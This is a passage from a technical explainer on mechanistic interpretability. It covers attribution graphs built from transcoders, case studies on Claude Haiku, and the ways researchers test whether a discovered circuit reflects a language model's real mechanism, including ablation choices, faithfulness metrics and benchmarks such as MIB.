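Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives the replacement model. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the research model's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because it used only tokens that the research model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Agreement depends heavily on the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement model of the smallest Qwen3 model on the paper's own task prompts.

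A copy that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add a constant, called an error node, equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) and the denominators that rescale the residual stream, using their values from the original run.

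The corrected copy, called the local replacement model, has exactly the same activations and output as the original model on this prompt. The correction guarantees this match however bad the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence that the copy reaches the answer by the same mechanism.

### Edges that add up

After freezing, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. A source feature s therefore contributes a fixed amount to the input of a later feature t, equal to its activation times a weight:

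A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t), with w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

Here d_{s,ℓ} is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ, e_t is the direction that t reads, and J_ℓ is the linear map that carries a vector from layer ℓ to t, directly along the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads. The sum runs over the layers from s up to the one before t. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains that one backward pass from t gives all its incoming edges exactly. This works because every path between the two features is linear, whereas attribution patching has to extrapolate from a gradient across nonlinearities. The edges are exact for the copy, though not necessarily for the original model.

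Features, the prompt's tokens and error nodes can all be sources. In this invented example, they feed a "Texas" feature:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "state" feature | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "European city" feature | 1.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| The token "Dallas" itself | | | 0.3 |
| Error node | | | 0.5 |
| **Input to "Texas"** | | | **3.0** |

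If the feature's threshold is 1.5, its activation is 3.0. Without the "Dallas" feature, the input would be 1.0, which is below the threshold, so the activation would fall to 0. The edge of 2.0 therefore correctly gives the "Dallas" feature's contribution to the input but understates the effect of removing that feature. The graph doesn't explain the error node's contribution of 0.5, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

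### From graph to diagram

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for the node it enters. "Dallas" then supplies 2.0/3.8, or 53%, of the input to "Texas". If "Texas" supplies half the input to the answer, "Dallas" has an influence of 0.26 along that path. With all the shares in a matrix A, the total influence over paths of every length is

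B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the answer, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges.

Researchers then label the surviving features by looking at the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote and their neighbours in the graph. Several features often have the same role in an answer. When the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here. Researchers merge such features by hand into a supernode, which becomes one box in the published diagram. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed.

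### Testing the graph on the original model

To test a supernode, the researchers change its features' activations and calculate how this would change the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer. They then fix those outputs at the new values in the original model, run the later layers, and record the effects on other features and the answer. Attention patterns stay frozen here too.

This test confirms some edges automatically. If A feeds B directly, suppressing A must lower B's input, because the edge and the experiment use the same fixed weights. The informative results are the indirect effects, such as whether lowering B then lowers C and changes the answer. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the answer. They also fixed their labels and groupings before measuring any effects.

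Setting features to zero often changes too little, so the researchers usually push them to negative multiples of their original values. They also try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. A success achieved this way shows that the features can change the answer, but it doesn't measure how much they normally contribute. In a more systematic check on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in each graph and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the graph's influence scores.

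### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that it both works out the state first and uses a learned association between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. These two groups jointly promote "Austin", partly through "say Austin" features. Another edge runs directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin", bypassing "Texas".

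Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". When the researchers suppressed "say a capital" itself, the model no longer answered with capitals.

The most convincing test used a second prompt, with Oakland instead of Dallas. Its graph had the same shape, with California in place of Texas. On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the shortcut alone had produced the answer, swapping the state features should have made no difference. But the experiment does not show how much each route contributed to the original answer, because a strong enough push on one route can outweigh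 the other. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, although some needed a stronger push.

Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap in Gemma-2-2B. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.303. They multiplied the "Texas" activations by −4 and the "California" activations by 10, so the same caveat applies.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

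Addition is a rare case in which researchers can observe everything a feature does, because they can record its activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, the graph has two main routes. One estimates the size of the result, leading from features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to a feature for sums near 92. The other handles the last digit, leading from a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 to features for sums ending in 5. Together, the two routes favour 95.

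The model needs something like this 6-and-9 feature because no single feature can detect a sum directly from the two digits. A feature's input is a weighted total, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same value as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two both exceed the threshold, at least one of the others must too. A feature for "the sum is 5" would therefore also respond to sums of 4 or 6, unless earlier features had already detected particular pairs of digits.

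Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit but still got the size of the sum roughly right. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6. The two routes can be separated, but the features don't behave exactly as their labels suggest.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before, with the two routes running in parallel. In their explanation, the model learned to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do arithmetic by a separate process that gives it no insight into its own method. Haiku's account is partly right, since the model does combine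 the 6 and the 9, but the graph contradicts the carrying and the step-by-step order.

The graph may not fully explain how models add, either. Other researchers have found evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, which, like the method in the graph, does not include carrying a 1. In a joint report from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors note that attribution graphs do not recover the helix. Transcoders learn to preserve information but not geometry, so they can "shatter" a smooth curve into many separate lookup features.

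Whatever its exact form, the 6-and-9 feature is also active where no sum is written out, as in citations of the journal *Polymer*. The year of a *Polymer* volume is its number plus 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature in that citation with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

### How much the graphs capture

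Two scores use error nodes to measure how complete a graph is. The completeness score is the share of nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the answer. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of the total influence on the answer that traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens.

If every node gets 80% of its input from explained sources, completeness is 0.8 however long the paths are. The replacement score is 0.8² = 0.64 when the influence passes through two such nodes and 0.8⁴ = 0.41 when it passes through four. Shorter paths are probably one reason why cross-layer transcoders get higher replacement scores. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 with per-layer ones.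 On a different prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

Pruning lowers the scores further. For a prompt about an acronym, the default settings left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while a looser threshold left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and they say that even in those cases the diagrams capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When a graph does work, an experienced reader can usually understand the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests. The researchers also warn that if a search with this method finds no problem, that is only modest evidence that the model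 is safe, because the search could easily have missed one.

### Explaining where attention goes

The method as described so far is least useful for questions like the one about helium. When a multiple-choice question asks what year the Second World War ended, Haiku picks (B), 1945. The graph correctly traces this answer to the letter B in the prompt, but that doesn't explain the choice, because the model chose B by attending to the right option and the method takes the attention pattern as given. The same problem arises with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word.

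Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. An attention head scores each earlier token (the key) against the current one (the query), and a softmax turns the scores into the attention pattern. The score is a product of the two residual streams with a fixed matrix W between them. Writing each stream as a sum of features splits the score into pairs:

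score = x_queryᵀ W x_key = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W v_j) + terms for biases and errors

Here a_i and u_i are the activation and direction of feature i on the query token, and b_j and v_j are those of feature j on the key token. Suppose an "aunt" feature on the query has activation 2, and the key has a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature with activation 3 and a "first name" feature with activation 1. If the bracketed weights are 0.5 and 0.2, the two pairs contribute 3.0 and 0.4 to the score, so most of it comes from the match between "aunt" and an aunt's name.

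In Haiku, they found that the important heads do favour names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" from the input to a small share of the heads, the model stopped repeating the name and suggested common names for aunts. For the multiple-choice question, the decisive heads responded to "correct answer" features on the tokens of the right option. Moving those features to another option shifted the model's choice. In the helium case, the obvious check would be whether the user's opinion activates such features on (B) or draws attention there in some other way.

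A second addition, head loadings, shows how much each head contributed to an edge. Computing these loadings is impractical between transcoder features that are many layers apart, because the number of routes through heads grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. This change makes edges through the MLPs nonlinear, and the attributions may hold only very close to the original prompt.

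Competition between tokens is also hard to see. If "Sally" scores 3.4 and its only rival scores 0, the softmax gives "Sally" about 97% of the attention. If the rival scores 3.0, "Sally" gets about 60%, yet the breakdown of its own score is the same in both cases. Researchers still have to look for important rivals by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) continues work on this part of the model by looking for the small subspaces in which queries and keys match, and finds interpretable ones in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B.

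### Other gaps

Sometimes error nodes dominate the graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled letters and random capitals, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. A transcoder is likely to reconstruct the model worst on unusual prompts like this one, which safety researchers especially want to understand. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but with diminishing returns.

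The graphs also include only active features, although an inactive one can matter just as much. Haiku has "can't answer" features that known names suppress. To explain why it invents a fact about an unknown person, we need to know why those features were off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the fictional Michael Batkin, so a second prompt was again needed.

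Labelling features is slow and error-prone. Working from text examples alone, the researchers first labelled the 6-and-9 feature as representing sums ending in 5, and noticed the error only because they could check addition completely. Features can also be narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries tended to make features even more specific, so reducing reconstruction error can conflict with finding features at a useful level of generality.

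Finally, each graph describes a single run. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors compare it to an execution trace, which can show how the model computed 57 + 39 but not how it computes x + y. Researchers could instead read the weights between features directly, since some of these are the same for every prompt. But millions of features share one residual stream, so many strong weights connect features that are never active together and have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues were able to interpret the weights for addition by restricting the analysis to features that are active on sums, but they found the weights hard to interpret for most other behaviours.

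### Replications and open tools

Training the dictionary takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a dictionary of 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics card, and that one of 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B takes about 3,844 hours. The dictionaries for Haiku are not public, so outsiders have had to test the method on smaller open models.

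Most of them use circuit-tracer, a library by Hanna and colleagues that computes, prunes and displays graphs and runs interventions on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It includes ready-made transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and the Qwen-3 family, though only the first two have cross-layer ones. Neuronpedia offers the same functions in a browser, and its users had made over 7,000 graphs by the time of the joint report. Hanna and colleagues reproduced the Dallas case and a finding about language. Gemma normally continues "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" in Spanish, but when they pushed the "Spanish" features to negative values, it switched to English and still wrote about basketball.

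According to the joint report, several independent implementations reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs generally made sense, though some parts were missing or impossible to interpret. In many cases error nodes blocked the important path, and the mechanisms in small models were often less interesting than those in Haiku. Cross-layer transcoders beat per-layer ones even with the same number of parameters, but not dramatically. Making the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's did not necessarily make the graphs more complete. When the researchers fine-tuned a set of transcoders for GPT-2 to do this, the KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the graphs' replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

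A mechanism that researchers already know is a hard test of a discovery method. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used the year-completion task on which Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC, with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier researchers had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress the others. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and looked for the same pattern. Many influential features did favour later years, but the pattern was less clean than in the neurons. One of the strongest features promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, and another contributed only when the starting year was 11. A third promoted even years after odd ones and was also active in phrases such as "pros and cons". Goodfire chose all its features from a single prompt, and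 suggests that combining several prompts might have filtered out the distracting ones.

Training feature dictionaries has become more accessible. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) used the library they present in *CLT-Forge* to train a dictionary of about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Compression cut the storage for the model's activations from around 20 terabytes to 4. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on this model and GPT-2. Their graphs still use frozen attention patterns.

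A full graph's high scores do not hold for a graph small enough to read. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) kept only the most important transcoder features for each prompt and measured how much of the model's logit difference they reproduced on the indirect object task. With the best selection method, 50 features recovered an average of 30% in Llama-3.2-1B and 34% in Gemma-2-2B. With 200 features, the averages were 43% and 55%, and the Gemma results varied widely from prompt to prompt.

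## Testing whether a circuit is the real mechanism

A circuit can reproduce a model's answer without being the mechanism the model uses to produce it. Most tests for this difference ablate everything outside the circuit and compare the result with that of the intact model.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria when they published the indirect object circuit. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F is the average logit difference when only the named components run normally. C∖K is C without the components in K.

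| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | \|F(M) − F(C)\| is small |
| Completeness | \|F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)\| is small for every set K of components in C |
| Minimality | For every component v in C, there is some set K, also in C, for which \|F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K and v))\| is large |

A faithfulness test can miss redundancy. Suppose two separate groups of heads, C₁ and C₂, can each produce the full logit difference of 3, and the model needs only one of them. C₁ alone is then perfectly faithful but leaves out half the mechanism. The completeness test reveals the omission. Removing K = C₁ from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit empty, with a score of 0, while the model still has C₂ and scores 3. In the larger circuit that contains both groups, removing one head from C₁ changes nothing while C₂ is intact. The minimality test therefore allows the researcher to remove C₂ first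 and then check whether removing the head changes the score.

The indirect object circuit came within 0.46 of the model's logit difference of 3.56, so it recovered 87%. Completeness was harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps between the circuit and the model, but a greedy search for bad cases found a gap of 3.09, so the circuit is not complete by Wang and colleagues' own definition. They also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers. It came within 0.1 of the model, closer than the full circuit, presumably because it lacked the heads that lower the right name's logit. Judged by faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit is better, but removing groups of heads showed that it was less complete.

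Minimality is weaker than it sounds. It requires each component to matter in some setting, but a smaller circuit might still do the job. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges. On the indirect object task, seven of the resulting circuits were small enough to check every subset, and only two of them had no smaller subset that was also faithful. (Some papers use "minimality" just to mean the share of the model's edges that the circuit contains.)

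### The choice of ablation

All three criteria depend on what replaces the ablated activations. In a hypothetical model, a later component produces the right answer if its total input exceeds 5. Part of that input comes from the circuit and part from the rest of the model.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| From the circuit | 4 | 2 |
| From the rest of the model | 2 | 6 |
| Total in the intact model | 6 | 8 |
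| Total with the rest set to zero | 4 | 2 |
| Total with the rest set to its mean | 8 | 6 |
| Total with the rest taken from the other prompt | 10 | 4 |

The same circuit gets both answers wrong under zero ablation, both right under mean ablation, and one right under resampling, where the replacement comes from the other prompt.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that the choice of ablation partly determines the task a circuit is tested on. Under mean ablation, the averaged activations still carry the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose which name. Under zero ablation, it must also work out that a name should come next. Failure under zero ablation therefore doesn't refute a claim about how the model chooses between names.

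Miller and colleagues identify six choices that researchers make when testing a circuit. Researchers choose what value replaces an ablated activation, how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, and at which tokens. They also choose whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier papers and found that no two used the same combination of choices.

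The choice of replacement values can greatly change a circuit's measured accuracy. In *Circuit Condensation*, circuits for completing Python documentation worked when the ablated edges were replaced with values from a corrupted prompt. With mean values, the accuracy of two of them fell to 0.00, while another still scored 0.92. This sensitivity seems to grow with the share of edges ablated, which is a problem because the small circuits that people can read require ablating the most edges.

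The result also depends on how strictly the test enforces the circuit's edges. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of the test in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The strict version keeps only the edges in the circuit. The lenient version, which they say most studies use, keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. In the largest model they tested, switching to the lenient version raised the accuracy of one set of edges by 85 percentage points.

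### When the worse circuit scores higher

A faithfulness score used to guide a circuit search should at least rank circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on fourteen tasks. Four use pretrained models with published circuits for identifying indirect objects, predicting later years, and completing acronyms and Python documentation. The other ten use small models built to contain a known circuit.

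Every comparison was between two circuits of equal size for the same task. Geng and colleagues scored faithfulness on 100 prompts as

F(S) = −average KL(intact model ‖ circuit S)

so a higher score means closer predictions. On 100 other prompts, they measured Q, the share of answers on which the circuit agreed with the intact model, including its mistakes. (For the year task, Q was the share of correct completions.) They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the lower Q had the higher F.

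They first made circuits without a discovery method, by swapping part of a known circuit, from one component up to 75% of it, for components outside it. When the replacement values were activations from other prompts, some pairs of circuits were misranked on each of the fourteen tasks, at rates from 0.7% to 16.3%. On the year task, switching to zero ablation raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the circuit with the higher score had a Q about 25 percentage points lower on average.

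They then ran four discovery methods, ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and Edge-SP, 30 times on each task. Edge-SP uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. For the four pretrained-model tasks, the table gives the share of pairs misranked and, in brackets, the average percentage-point loss in Q from choosing the higher-scoring circuit.

| Method | Another prompt | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
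| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

With activations from another prompt, the overall rate was 16.4% when circuits were scored by logit difference and 17.6% when they were scored by probability difference, both similar to the rate for KL. On the models with known circuits, the KL rates ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%.

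The column for another prompt covers the usual practice. Misranking there is fairly common, but the resulting loss is small. With 100 test prompts, a loss of one percentage point is one answer, so many of these pairs were nearly tied.

Q may also not identify the better circuit. Suppose the intact model gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 counts as disagreeing, although its KL divergence is only 0.0008, while one that gives them 0.90 and 0.10 counts as agreeing, with a divergence of 0.49. More fundamentally, Q itself uses an ablation, because everything outside the circuit is replaced with activations from other prompts when the circuit answers the held-out prompts. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering the mechanism, so they have shown that F and Q disagree, but not that F rejects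 the true circuit.

Their explanation is that ablation changes the inputs to the components inside the circuit, and that some circuits happen to perform better with the altered inputs. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that were misranked on both sets of prompts and differed in Q by at least half a point. They then restored some of the ablated connections to their values in the intact model and scored both circuits again. This reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections, typically 17 connections, was enough.

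This is good evidence that the altered inputs contribute to misranking. But Geng and colleagues tried up to 50 restorations per pair and counted a success if any of them worked on both sets of prompts, so the 96% overstates how reliable a single restoration is. Interpreting that figure also requires knowing how often the same search could turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. Geng and colleagues don't recommend restoration as a new score, since the restored signals may give the circuit information it could not compute itself.

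### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfect score would not guarantee that only one circuit earns it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined this in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They were trained on Boolean functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is true. Researchers usually either find a circuit and then interpret it, or propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network, and neither approach led to a unique explanation:

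- Several circuits reproduced the network's outputs without error.
- A single circuit had several valid interpretations.
- Several algorithms correctly predicted the effect of every swap of internal values between inputs.
- A single algorithm matched several different parts of the network's activations equally well.

The number of valid explanations grew quickly with network size. These tests do not make the mechanism identifiable.

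Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits in real language models amount to different mechanisms. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and should continue with "D". They divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

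In the largest model, most of the variation between circuits from different bands came from the extraction itself. Two such circuits shared on average only 37% of their combined edges, but two runs on the same band shared only 39%.

To test whether the remaining difference mattered, the researchers added the edges found for only one band to those common to all five conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the other conditions, so edges that appeared specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the fully shared edges and a complete circuit. The researchers also copied the residual stream at the final token from a run with words from one band into a run with words from another. The output followed the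 copied activation at least 94% of the time.

A test that finds no difference may be insensitive, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six of these models, direct ablations had already confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the same methods detected the difference. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement again found circuits that looked different but worked on each other's inputs.

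These results are consistent with the identifiability argument, since they confirm that many circuits pass the same test. They also suggest that on this task the circuits are mostly different selections from one mechanism. But the study didn't examine token positions or features within a component, and it provides little evidence about whether one circuit has several valid interpretations. Differences between circuits are also not always harmless. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work in which different sentence templates for the indirect object task led to systematically different circuits. They recommend running the discovery method several times and keeping the edges that recur in most runs.

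### A transcoder can take another route

Attribution graphs raise a further problem, because a transcoder may compute an MLP's outputs differently from the MLP itself. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a preliminary note from Anthropic, shows how this can happen even within a single layer.

The layer in the example takes the absolute value of each input separately, using two simple units:

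|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. A transcoder trained on varied inputs learns these two units for each coordinate. Olah then frequently repeated one input during training, a vector with 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a new feature, absent from the original layer, that detects this whole input and outputs the whole answer.

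The sparsity penalty explains why. Considering only those three coordinates, the honest solution needs three active features for the input (1, 1, 1). A single feature could do the same job:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) · (1, 1, 1)

On the repeated input, the sum is 3 and the output is the correct (1, 1, 1). On (1, 1, 0.5), this feature by itself would give (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 1, 0.5). In Olah's experiments, such features became more likely with more repetition and a stronger sparsity penalty. Training text for language models contains a lot of repeated text, such as licences and boilerplate.

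The two routes give the same output at (1, 1, 1) but respond differently to small changes, which the Jacobian records. Raising x₁ slightly in the original layer changes only the first output. In the shortcut it changes all three:

| Original layer | Shortcut |
|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 |

Jacobian matching adds the squared differences between the two matrices to the training loss, here 6 × 1² = 6:

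‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Computing the full matrices for a large model would take too much computation, so Olah multiplies both by a random vector v and penalises ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖². On average, this equals the penalty on the difference between the full matrices, up to a constant. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised feature but left some other features slightly distorted.

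The transcoder can also improve the match artificially by adding features that are barely active but have large weights, which change its Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. A perfect match may not even be desirable, because when a model spreads features over shared neurons, its Jacobian also includes small effects from unrelated features.

A single-layer transcoder can diverge only so far from the model's computation, because it must reproduce that layer's output in one step. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom because its early features can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) tests this on a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. According to the blog version, the network computes whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. Its first layer compares each pair,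 and its second layer combines the results.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output but never used a second-layer feature. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer that wrote the final answer directly. A graph built from it would show a one-step computation, yet removing the second-layer neuron from the original network stops that network from producing the right answer.

The usual sparsity penalty favours such shortcuts. When an active feature writes equally strongly to four layers instead of one, the length of its combined output vector only doubles (√4 = 2), which raises the penalty far less than activating new features in the later layers would. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders showed no such imbalance. This fits the explanation but doesn't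 prove it, because nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2. Still, it means that shorter paths and higher replacement scores aren't clear evidence in favour of cross-layer transcoders.

### Models with known circuits

Hand-built networks provide a known circuit to compare against, but they hardly resemble trained models. As a compromise, *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to contain a chosen circuit. During training, the researchers swap components' activations between inputs. A swap inside the circuit must change the output as the intended algorithm implies, and a swap outside it must leave the output unchanged.

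On these models, ACDC recovered the true circuits much better than methods that learn a mask over the model's parts, and about as well as EAP-IG. *InterpBench* treats passing these tests as a minimum standard, since a method that fails them is unlikely to work on a large language model. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds eight more cases. These tests check only whether a method finds the right parts, so *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on *InterpBench* to test whether an AI agent can explain what the parts do.

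Tests with known circuits also show that agreement with the model's answers is weak evidence that a circuit is the real mechanism. On all ten *InterpBench* tasks that Geng and colleagues used, the circuits found by EAP-IG agreed with the intact model at least as often, on average, as the known circuit did. On one task, the EAP-IG circuits agreed 100% of the time and the known circuit 97.8%. Choosing the circuit with the highest agreement would often have meant rejecting the true one.

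### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, is the closest thing to a common standard for ordinary language models. One of its two tracks compares circuit discovery methods on identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, and two sets of multiple-choice questions, in models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The other compares methods for finding where a model represents a particular concept. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on both tracks.

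For each task, a method submits circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. The benchmark ablates everything else, using values from a paired prompt, and computes

f = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(model) − m(nothing)]

where m is the logit difference and "nothing" means that every component is ablated. It then summarises f across circuit sizes k in two ways:

CPR = ∫ f dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk

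CPR measures how well a circuit does the task, so higher is better, while CMD measures its distance from the full model, so lower is better. If f is 0.5 over half the range and 1.5 over the other half, CPR is 1, as it would be for a perfect match, but CMD is 0.5. CMD is more relevant for explanation because a circuit that outperforms the model has left something out.

These are the results for two of the eleven combinations of task and model, on test data that the competitors could not see:

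| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2: CMD | CPR | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5: CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | – | 0.73 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.04 | 1.19 |
| Stable edges | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.08 | 1.04 |

The hybrid ensemble averages the scores from three versions of EAP and a method that learns which edges to prune. It had the highest CPR in all three settings where its team submitted it. The stable-edges method drops edges whose estimated effect changes sign between samples, then chooses among the rest by numerical optimisation. It had the best or joint best CMD in four of its nine settings, though the differences were often only 0.01. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, it did much worse than plain EAP, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.09.

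A CPR of 2.43 means the circuits' logit differences were on average more than twice the model's. Those circuits would have a CMD of at least 1.43, so the two scores in that row must come from different circuits. In practice, a method finds one set of circuits to perform the task and another to match the model.

Newer methods have done well on CMD. Arora and colleagues report that RelP has the lowest CMD on three of the five Llama-3.1 tasks and the second lowest on the other two. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares two other methods, JuntaLearner and MAttr, on twelve combinations of task and model. MAttr gets the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshoot the model. JuntaLearner has a much lower average CMD, about 0.24 compared with 0.92. These figures come from the public test data and from circuits of whole components, so they don't belong in the same ranking as the competition results.

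A method that ranks high on the leaderboard can still do poorly on a new task. On Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, ACDC's circuits reached 88% to 96% accuracy in the four larger models, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size reached only 2% to 15%. The researchers point out that EAP-IG ranks each edge separately, so the highest-scoring edges may not connect.

### What a circuit claim should report

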